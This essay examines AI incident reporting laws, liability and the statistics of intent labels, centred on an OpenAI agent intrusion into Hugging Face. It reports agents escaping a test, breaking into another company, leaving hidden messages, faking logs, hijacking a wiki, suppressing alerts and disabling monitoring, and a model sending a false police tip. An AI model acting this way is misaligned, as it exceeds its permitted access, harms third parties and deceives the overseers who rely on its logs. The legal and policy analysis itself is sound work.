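The evidence of deception became much stronger in late August, after Snow had testified, when METR published its investigation. METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on July 20, so a 15-day reporting deadline from that date would have fallen on August 4. OpenAI had the logs and could have looked for signs of deception sooner, but the outside investigators who described the deception publicly needed more than the 15 days the law allows.

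Arnold and Llerena argue that deception should be enough to trigger a report but should not be required for one. A reporting duty exists to produce information about an event, they argue, but under SB 53 a developer may need much of that information before it knows whether the duty applies.

The officials' reading is reasonable, because the catastrophic risk condition would be hard to satisfy even with METR's findings. But one could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating to break into another company and falsifying their logs demonstrate such a risk. The statute does not specify how much evidence is enough. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill of his would have covered the intrusion, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

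The answer is less certain in the EU. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. They rely mainly on Commission guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. As Fischer and Presta point out, that guidance is not binding, and the intrusion arguably caused none of the four harms listed in the Act itself.

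The result could have been different if the files the agents stole from Hugging Face had contained people's private information. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to consider the incident serious, even though the agents' behavior would have been the same.

A second objection is that the incident began in a test, and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption, in Article 2(8), probably puts the intrusion outside the reporting rules altogether. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and according to MLex (2026), lawmakers and lawyers are unsure how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test.

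The case for the exemption seems weak here. Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world even though OpenAI never planned to test anything on them. Arnold and Llerena also identify one of the two models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and describe only the other as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, an exemption for models not yet on sale would be hard to apply to it.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the intrusion anyway, so nobody had to settle the question first. The office found the disclosure insufficient, Fischer and Presta write. OpenAI has been less consistent about other incidents. It filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when it did so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It filed no formal report on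 the RubyGems incident, the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). This suggests that the Commission could not yet count incidents from the reports it receives.

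### Reporting without a legal duty

The OECD's common reporting framework is a voluntary format for governments and companies, intended as a global benchmark. It uses the OECD's outcome-based definition of an incident, so a near miss does not qualify, whatever the people involved intended. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase for mandatory reporting that builds on the OECD's definition but adds near misses.

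The framework handles purpose better than the statutes do in one respect, because a reporter who is unsure about purpose can still file a report. Harm determines whether an event qualifies, and the reporter can then mark misuse on the form as a way the system was connected with the harm. However, the form groups intentional misuse and overreliance under one heading, which makes that answer less useful.

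No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of its limits. In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process. These steps pressure companies, especially those that want government contracts, but they are not a statute that defines when a company must report and sets a penalty for failing to do so.

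The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the voluntary guidance that introduced the term "control incident". According to Hoefer, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face intrusion was both, so OpenAI could have reported it as a control incident and Hugging Face as a cybersecurity incident. An agency that adds the two kinds of report together would need to link them to avoid counting the intrusion twice.

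The guidance also covers control near misses, which are events that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but stopped short of one. It asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. The state laws require far less. Arnold and Llerena describe a report under those laws as little more than a date and a short summary.

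Of the federal and state rules described here, only the federal guidance uses human purpose to decide what counts, because it excludes events caused mainly by an adversary's instructions. The exclusion helps agencies distinguish a model that somebody manipulated from one that crossed a limit unprompted, and these problems need different fixes. But a company often will not know which happened when it first has to decide whether to report. Since the task force is concerned with both control incidents and attacks, a better first report would describe the conduct and list the adversary's role as "undetermined" until someone investigates.

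Fast reporting also depends on fast detection. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department in early October, which would probably have met a 15-day deadline that began on discovery. The police still complained of a delay of roughly two months. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened that delay by a few days at most, while better monitoring could have shortened it by weeks.

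Congress may eventually replace this patchwork. In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that includes incident reporting and a single national standard, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). If the bill used California's definition, the same gap would exist nationwide.

### Should harm be the trigger?

Harm is a good basis for a legal duty because a company can usually establish that someone has died without deciding what an attacker wanted or whether a model meant to deceive anyone. Outsiders can also check whether the harm occurred, so a company that stays silent has little room to argue later that it interpreted the rule differently. These advantages are greatest for deaths and injuries. Whether property damage is "serious", or whether a company has infringed a fundamental right, can be as contentious as intent.

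A high threshold also limits the number of reports. AI developers have had tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behavior, by one account in Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. If each one required an urgent report, companies would spend time on forms instead of containment, and a small state office could overlook the few reports that mattered most.

A harm threshold gives regulators very little information about rare but severe dangers. As an invented example, suppose that agents break out of their limits 20,000 times in a year, and that each breakout has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing someone. The probability that no breakout is fatal is (1 − 1/50,000)^20,000, or about 67 percent. A regulator that receives reports only of fatal incidents would probably receive none, and could not distinguish that year from one in which agents never broke out.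 If the number of breakouts tripled to 60,000, the regulator would still have a 30 percent chance of receiving no reports.

Even when a government receives a report, it may already know about the incident. Arnold and Llerena observe that a government would hear about massive damage or loss of life even without a reporting law.

Harm thresholds in reporting laws miss attempted misuse. If someone gets a model's help with an attack on a power grid and the grid's operators stop it in time, neither California's law nor the AI Act clearly requires a report. The next attacker may succeed with the same method. AI companies describe some of these attempts in their threat reports, but they choose which ones to publish.

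GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, uses the Hugging Face intrusion as its main example of what current rules fail to capture. One of its seven recommendations would extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and another would extend it to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change would settle the dispute over whether an escaped test model is exempt in the EU.

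The other five concern what happens around a report:

- Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Developers would have to make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it.
- The rules would specify which data developers must keep.
- Regulators would try out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
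- Developers would have to plan repairs, show that they had made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

More reliable tracing might have shortened the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure that an AI agent had attacked it and OpenAI's announcement that the models were its own. It would also help with misuse, since a victim who can identify the company behind an agent can ask that company who gave the instructions.

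Near misses are hard to define clearly enough for companies to know when they have had one. OpenAI has suggested that California require developers to report model behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Because this trigger is based on conduct, it would plainly cover the Hugging Face intrusion without anyone having to decide whether the agents were deceptive. It would leave out an agent that submits false visa applications or sends a false tip to the police, since neither act bypasses anyone's security. Read literally, it could also cover a security tester who breaks into a client's system with permission, so the law would need an exception for authorized work.

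A wider trigger doesn't have to produce thousands of urgent reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the scope of a duty to its burden. A developer could send brief notices for a broad range of events, combine less serious ones in a periodic summary, and write detailed reports only for the most serious. California already receives quarterly summaries about internal use, which could also include counts of near misses and attempted misuse. The law would then count events based on observed behavior and use harm to set how quickly and fully a company has to report them.

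Companies may resist filing even short notices if they fear the notices will be used against them. As Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A safe harbor could reduce that fear, but lawmakers would have to decide how much protection to give a company whose report describes harm to someone else.

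## What liability needs from the record

The facts that plaintiffs and prosecutors need from an incident record depend on the kind of case.

| Kind of case | What someone must prove | Where a record helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | A prohibited act and, usually, a mental state | Instructions, permission, evidence of purpose |
| Negligence | A careless failure to prevent foreseeable harm | Safeguards, earlier incidents, dates when the company learned of them |
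| Product liability | A defect that caused damage | Model version, observed behavior, type of damage |
| Consumer protection | A deceptive or unfair business practice | Public safety claims, behavior that contradicts them |

### Whom can a hacking law reach?

In the invoice fraud, prosecutors would have to show that the caller meant to steal. They could prove this with the caller's messages and bank records, without deciding whether anything was wrong with the voice tool. It is harder to say whom they could charge when a model breaks into a computer without being told to.

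The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients, describe offenses with different mental states:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information
- accessing a computer with intent to defraud
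- knowingly transmitting code and thereby intentionally causing damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage as a result

A model is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to charge a human or a company. No court has yet decided how to determine intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. Cohen and colleagues think there is a plausible case against OpenAI, the developer, under the recklessness offense for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI deliberately reduced its models' safeguards, told them to exploit software flaws and left the test environment connected to the outside.

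Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. This weakens the argument, because OpenAI meant its models to stay inside the test environment.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not fully solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. But he had written it to spread to other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car's system, but Porsche had chosen to send the update. A prosecutor in the Hugging Face case would need a further argument, perhaps that OpenAI was practically certain its models would get out, or that the models' access counts as the company's own.

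The CFAA also lets victims sue for damage or loss, but they must show a violation of the statute, so they face the same difficulty.

Charging a developer as an accomplice is harder still. Just Security explains that an accomplice must consciously participate in the crime, and that knowing about it is not enough. The voice company would not become the fraudster's accomplice just because it knew some of its customers were probably criminals.

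British law may have a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious cyber harm should be an offense. With such an offense, prosecutors could rely on how the company prepared and contained the system, without having to prove that anyone intended the access.

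A single field marked "intentional" or "unintentional" does little to help determine liability, because the CFAA treats access and damage separately. A more useful record would include the operator's instructions to the agent, which systems the agent had permission to enter, who reduced the safeguards, and what that person knew about the risk.

### Foreseeable harm

A negligence claimant must show that the company had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and thereby caused damage. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that if agents hack other companies more often, it could become easier to argue that the next breach was foreseeable.

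Incident records can matter in cases about other companies. OpenAI called the July intrusion "unprecedented". A developer that loses control of an agent in the same way in 2027 could not make the same claim, because a dated public description of the first escape would show that the danger was known.

For liability, indexing incidents by behavior works better than indexing them by intent. A lawyer for the victim of a voice-cloning fraud would want to find earlier cases in which the same tool cloned a voice without consent, including pranks. A search limited to malicious cases would miss some of the warnings received by the company behind the tool.

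California's attorney general relies on foreseeability in a suit filed against OpenAI in November 2026, although the claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

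Dates matter in such a case. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August account instead describes an alert from its own monitoring. A timeline with the underlying alerts and messages would help a court much more than a label for the cause.

### When a criminal comes between developer and victim

If a person deliberately misuses a model, the developer can argue that this person's decision broke the causal chain between the product and the victim's harm. US lawyers call such a decision a superseding cause. Courts are generally more willing to accept this defense if the crime was hard to foresee, and less willing if the risk of that crime was the reason for taking precautions. A landlord who doesn't fix a broken front-door lock may be liable when a burglar robs a tenant, because locks exist to keep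 burglars out.

A voice-cloning company that doesn't check for consent is in a position similar to the landlord's, since impersonation is an obvious danger of its product. The fraudster also used an email program to send the forged invoice, but the program's maker has a much better defense. Almost any means of communication can be used to lie, and there may be no reasonable way to design an email program to prevent that. The fraudster's intent is the same in both claims, but the claims differ in how specific the danger was and what each company could have done about it.

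Purpose still matters to these claims. A third party's carelessness is generally less likely than a deliberate crime to break the chain of causation, so the voice company might have a weaker defense in the prank case than in the fraud case. But a court would have to look closely at what the prankster intended, because the prankster meant to deceive someone without causing a loss.

### Europe's new product liability rules

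Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states must adopt it into national law by the same date. They have little room to deviate from it, according to Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI*. The 1985 directive it replaces still applies to older products. An AI system released earlier could still come under the new rules if an update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

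The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation, also exclude "information", such as the content of e-books. A developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong medical advice is information. A patient could reply that, unlike an e-book, the software generated the advice in response to a question. The patient's argument seems stronger, but courts will have to decide.

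Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. The company that paid the forged invoice could not use the directive, and neither could Arup or Hugging Face, though all three might have claims under other laws. A lawyer would need to know who suffered the damage and what kind it was before asking about anyone's intent.

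A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, listed foreseeable "use and misuse". Lawmakers removed "misuse" from the article, but a recital still counts misuse as foreseeable use if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behavior of children.

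These examples suggest carelessness rather than crime. Another recital, about when a court should presume a defect, limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". If a poisoner got instructions from a chatbot, the victim's family would struggle to use that presumption, because the poisoner's behavior was unlawful. They could still try to prove directly that a chatbot that gives such instructions is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

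If they proved this, and that the defect contributed to the death, the poisoner's crime would not reduce the developer's liability. Article 13 rules out such a reduction when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. The wrongdoer's conduct may still affect whether the product was defective under the directive.

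A developer cannot escape liability just because nobody intended a model's behavior. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states can restrict this defense. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the manufacturer had it. A public incident record could therefore undermine the defense even if nobody at the company had read it.

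Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* points out that the directive has become more important because the EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive. The proposal would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by a company's fault.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and that the complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful.

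The states cite examples of ChatGPT's behavior, alleging that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They point to warnings from whistleblowers and other internal critics to show what OpenAI knew about the dangers. They also argue that some safeguards were easy to get around and that the company tested too little before each release. The suits also cite OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa adds a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

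A patient who asks for medical advice wants to get better and someone planning a shooting wants to kill, so an intent-based database would put the two cases in different categories. The attorneys general can put them in the same complaint because in both cases they allege that the product was dangerous and the company had claimed otherwise.

No court has decided whether the eight states' allegations against OpenAI are true. The company replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

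Florida had already sued in June, and its case shows more clearly how a state can bring claims over a product when a violent user directly caused the harm. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters. It claims negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and argues that OpenAI had a duty to warn of dangers even from unintended uses of ChatGPT.

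For the design claim, Florida argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence". The word "proactively" matters because OpenAI would find it harder to blame everything on the user if the chatbot raised the idea of violence itself. The company's position would be stronger if the user asked repeatedly and got around several refusals. A chat log can show which of these happened, so an incident record should include that information whenever the log is available.

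Florida also seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation of its consumer protection law. Under that law, a violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. A database editor who marks an incident "intentional" because the violation was called willful could be wrong, since a company can meet this definition without wanting to deceive or hurt anyone.

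### Why each side prefers a label

A company that labels an incident "misuse" directs attention to the user, who broke its rules and may have committed a crime. The label helps the company argue that the product worked and someone else caused the harm. A claimant often has reason to prefer "malfunction". Under the EU directive, for example, a court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

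Calling an incident misuse or malfunction can hurt the party that relies on the label. One report of misuse may help a company blame a user, but a hundred similar reports show that it knew what users were doing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports could be used this way, although they could also show that the companies looked for abuse and acted on it. A claimant who alleges a malfunction may have trouble if the product worked as its designers intended, as the voice tool did. That claimant would do better to challenge the design.

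In the Hugging Face complaint, California's attorney general dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI's decisions rather than a malfunction. This makes sense as a legal strategy, because a machine that goes rogue sounds like an accident nobody could have prevented.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson described the problem as one that every major AI lab has identified. If every lab knows about the problem, it is harder to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen it, though the spokesperson's point may be a fair objection to suing only one company.

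A database editor should be wary of copying a cause or intent label from a company's statement or a complaint, since both sides have something to gain. The editor can record who used the label and when.

### Do intent labels serve liability better?

Courts consider intent when they judge a person who misused an AI system, for example to distinguish a fraudster from a prankster. But an intent label in an incident database usually rests on news stories and doesn't prove what the person intended. For a lawyer, the entry is mainly useful for finding better evidence.

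Intent labels are much less useful for claims against developers. The state suits depend on what the products did, what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. The attacker's purpose can matter when a court decides whether the misuse was a superseding cause, but the court also has to ask whether the company should have expected that kind of wrongdoing.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) comes closer to what these claims need. It examines 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the AIAAIC repository, and its taxonomy records causes, responsible entities and who disclosed each incident. It found that many incidents resulted from poor organizational decisions and failures to comply with the law. A field that recorded only whether a malicious person or a faulty system was responsible would miss these causes.

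In this taxonomy, "responsible" reflects the researchers' reading of public reports and is not a finding of liability. The study also found that developers rarely disclosed incidents and that internal processes, which a negligence claimant needs to know about, were therefore underrepresented. Few of the incidents led to legal action, so there are few judgments to check the labels against.

### When a candid report becomes evidence

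Companies have good reason to expect others to use their reports against them. In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had run the test without the software that normally stops models from pursuing risky cyber activity. California's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. As Boone reports, it also cites research OpenAI published a month later, finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

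Withholding information carries its own risk. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company then refused to give details and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and this alleged refusal is now part of the case against OpenAI.

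The EU directive gives companies a stronger reason to keep and disclose records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, or if the product lacks logging that safety law requires. Records can also protect a company. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to document every decision about safeguards before they make it, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness.

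None of this gives a company much reason to report an incident that nobody else has noticed. GovAI's proposed safe harbor is meant to provide one. Lawmakers could, for instance, stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to obtain the logs and question the engineers. Similarly, US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things.

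Protecting the report while leaving the underlying facts open to victims is a better compromise than full immunity. It would reduce companies' fear of reporting but not remove it, because plaintiffs could still use the report to work out where to look. Full immunity would reduce that fear further, but the losses would fall on injured people, who had no say in whether the company took the risk.

The safe harbor should not depend on whether the company calls an incident intentional. If it covered only accidents, companies would have a reason to report everything as an accident, making the records less accurate when the safe harbor was supposed to improve them. Lawmakers could instead require a prompt and complete description of what the system did and what the company knew, and withdraw the protection if the logs later showed that the company had left out something important.

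## How unknown intent distorts the statistics

A lawyer who doubts an intent label can look for better evidence, but someone who counts hundreds of labels to estimate what share of AI incidents is malicious usually has to accept them, mistakes included. A coder (the person or program that assigns the labels) will label some frauds as accidents and some accidents as frauds. These mistakes partly cancel out but seldom do so exactly, so the estimated share would usually be inaccurate even if the database contained every AI incident.

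### From the true share to the recorded share

Three numbers determine the share of incidents that a database records as malicious:

- **Sensitivity (s):** the share of malicious incidents that the coder labels malicious
- **False-positive rate (f):** the share of all other incidents that the coder wrongly labels malicious
- **True share (π):** the share of incidents that really are malicious

The correct labels make up sπ of all incidents. The other incidents are a share of 1 − π, and the coder wrongly labels a fraction f of them. The recorded share, p, is the sum:

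p = sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose a database adds 1,000 incidents a year, of which 400 are malicious each year. The coder's false-positive rate stays at 5 percent, but a better method raises sensitivity from 60 to 80 percent in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious incidents | 400 | 400 |
| Labeled malicious, correctly | 240 | 320 |
| Labeled malicious, wrongly | 30 | 30 |
| Recorded share | 27% | 35% |

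A newspaper could report that malicious incidents had risen by almost a third, although only the coder had changed.

An analyst who knows s and f can undo the error. Subtracting f from both sides of the formula leaves p − f = (s − f)π, so

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

This gives (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.40 for the first year and (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40 for the second. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels from language models.

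In the example, the recorded share is too low in both years, but it would be too high if malicious incidents were rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 incidents were malicious, the second-year coder would find 8 of them, wrongly label about 50 others malicious, and record a share of 5.8 percent instead of 1 percent.

Pinterest has this problem when it estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. It therefore focuses on reducing false positives when it writes instructions for the language model that labels the content, as long as the model still finds enough of the real violations (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

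### When the correction fails

The correction can make the estimate less accurate if the error rates are out of date. An analyst who corrected the second year's 35 percent with the first year's sensitivity would get about 55 percent. That is 15 percentage points too high, whereas the uncorrected figure was 5 points too low.

It also fails when s is close to f. If the two are equal, the coder is as likely to label an incident malicious whether or not it is, so the recorded share is the same whatever the true share is. If they are nearly equal, small errors have large effects. Suppose that s is 20 percent, f is 15 percent and the recorded share is 16 percent. The estimated true share is then 20 percent, but it would be 33 percent if f were 14 percent, and zero if f were 16 percent. With the first-year coder in the example, the same one-point errors in f would move the estimate by only about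 one point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability and warns that the margin of error can grow sharply.

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the corrected share is negative, and therefore impossible, whenever the recorded share is below the false-positive rate. An analyst would notice that error, but a recorded share of zero is more dangerous because it looks like good news. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. By one measure, the checker caught only about 20 percent of the problems, and in one test it reported none. The paper concludes that people can infer almost nothing about the true rate from such a zero unless they check some of the cases independently.

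Analysts usually have to estimate s and f from a sample of cases whose true labels they know. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, estimated sensitivity from 70 pairs. The model got 61 right, or 87 percent, but with so few pairs the real figure could easily be 8 points higher or lower. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, stresses that the margin of error around a corrected share has to include this uncertainty.

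The sample also has to resemble the cases the analyst applies the correction to. The study of AI reviewers measured its model's errors only on pairs that included an AI-written comment and assumed the same error rates for pairs written by two humans, an assumption it calls "plausible but untested". A similar assumption would be hard to defend for AI incidents. A coder may recognize nearly every voice-cloning fraud but misclassify many requests to a chatbot for dangerous instructions, so error rates from one group could badly distort the correction for the other.

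For intent labels in AI incident databases, nobody has published either rate, and figures for agreement between coders can't replace them.

### What the "unclear" category does

Coders who can choose "unclear" don't have to guess, but the analyst then has to decide how to count those cases. The safest approach is to calculate the share of deliberate incidents twice, first as if none of the unclear cases were deliberate and then as if all of them were. The table gives both figures for the published counts from CSET's first taxonomy and from the MIT taxonomy, both applied to incidents in the AI Incident Database.

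| | CSETv0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or intentional | 4 | 416 |
| Accident or unintentional | 72 | 560 |
| Unclear or other | 24 | 12 |
| Lowest share | 4% | 42.1% |
| Highest share | 28% | 43.3% |
| Share without the unclear cases | 5.3% | 42.6% |

Many analysts would drop the unclear cases. For CSET, this leaves 4 deliberate cases out of 76, or 5.3 percent. That figure is right only if the same share of the 24 unclear cases, about one, was deliberate. But annotators chose "unclear" when the evidence was contradictory or too thin, and people who plan harm have more reason than others to leave little evidence. If half of the unclear cases were deliberate, the overall share would be 16 percent.

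CSET's range is 24 points wide and MIT's is 1.2 points wide. The two taxonomies define intent differently and cover different incidents, and MIT's coder was a language model that chose "other" in only 12 cases. The narrower range therefore does not show that MIT's coder had more information about intent.

Even those 12 cases do not measure doubt very well. According to the AI Incident Database, "other" covers both risks whose intent a source does not clearly specify and risks that can occur intentionally or unintentionally. A coder could be quite sure that an incident belongs to the second group.

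The range reflects only the cases the coder marks "unclear", so a coder who never uses that label produces a range of zero width, however many labels are wrong. Applying two hypothetical pairs of error rates to MIT's 42.1 percent shows how much larger the uncertainty could be. The true share would be 67 percent if s were 60 percent and f were 5 percent, but 32 percent if s were 90 percent and f were 20 percent. The published counts don't rule out either pair.

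Designers can make a program record more uncertainty. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compared a security organization's list of risks with recorded incidents, had three language models independently classify 6,639 incidents and treated disagreement among them as a sign that an incident was ambiguous. An intent coder could similarly enter "undetermined" whenever the models disagreed. This would flag incidents whose descriptions support several readings, but not those whose descriptions are clear but wrong.

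### Why the errors are not random

The formula uses one sensitivity for all malicious incidents, but some attackers are much easier to recognize than others. The workers who told ChatGPT that their occupation was "scammer" left no doubt about their purpose. A skilled attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking requests, each from a different account, looks like several ordinary programmers.

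Suppose that 300 of the 400 malicious incidents in the first year involve careless attackers, and that the coder recognizes 75 percent of these. The other 100 involve skilled attackers, and the coder recognizes 15 percent. Overall sensitivity is (225 + 15) / 400, or 60 percent, as before. If 100 of the careless attackers then become skilled, there are 200 of each. The coder now recognizes 150 + 30 incidents, so sensitivity falls to 45 percent. The recorded share drops from 27 to 21 percent, which would look like an improvement even though the attackers had become more dangerous.

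These differences also make it harder to measure the error rates. Most cases with a confirmed intent are ones in which police caught a suspect or a court reached a verdict, and careless attackers are probably overrepresented among them. If an analyst checked the coder only against careless attackers, sensitivity would appear to be 75 percent, and the correction would raise the first year's 27 percent to 31 percent instead of 40.

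Dobi and colleagues deal with a similar problem at Pinterest, where risky content may be harder to label than the rest. They estimate the error rates from a random part of the same sample they use for the main measurement, not from whatever examples are available. The maintainers of an incident database could likewise thoroughly investigate a random sample of incidents. They would still fail to establish the purpose of some, but they would learn how often that happens.

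News coverage, the main source for public databases, probably causes errors in the opposite direction. A story with an attacker is easier to tell than one about a badly configured test, so reporters have some reason to look for an attacker. Victims may also assume there was one, as Hugging Face did in its first disclosure. A coder who relies on such accounts will label some accidents malicious, which raises f.

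Missed malicious incidents and incidents wrongly labeled malicious could even cancel out in the total. If 400 of 1,000 incidents were malicious, and a coder missed 160 of them and wrongly labeled 160 of the other 600 as malicious, the recorded share would still be correct at 40 percent. But 320 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong, and anyone who used them to study how attackers behave would include 160 incidents that weren't malicious and leave out 160 that were.

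### Gunshot wounds recorded as accidents

American hospitals have labeled intent for decades, and researchers have measured how often the labels are wrong. A medical records coder reads the chart of a patient with a gunshot wound and enters a code for assault, accident, self-harm, legal intervention (such as a shooting by police) or undetermined intent. The coder did not see the shooting and relies on what other people wrote down, much like the editor of an incident database.

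Miller, Azrael and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding*, checked these codes for 1,227 patients at three hospitals. They read the medical records, assigned an intent under detailed rules and compared it with the hospital's code. They classified 837 of the shootings as assaults. The hospitals' coders had labeled only 555 of these as assaults and 234, or 28 percent, as accidents.

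The coders' sensitivity for assault was therefore 66.3 percent. They had also labeled 26 of the 390 other cases as assaults, a false-positive rate of 6.7 percent. The true share of assaults was 68.2 percent, and the formula gives the share in the hospital data:

0.663 × 0.682 + 0.067 × 0.318 ≈ 0.474

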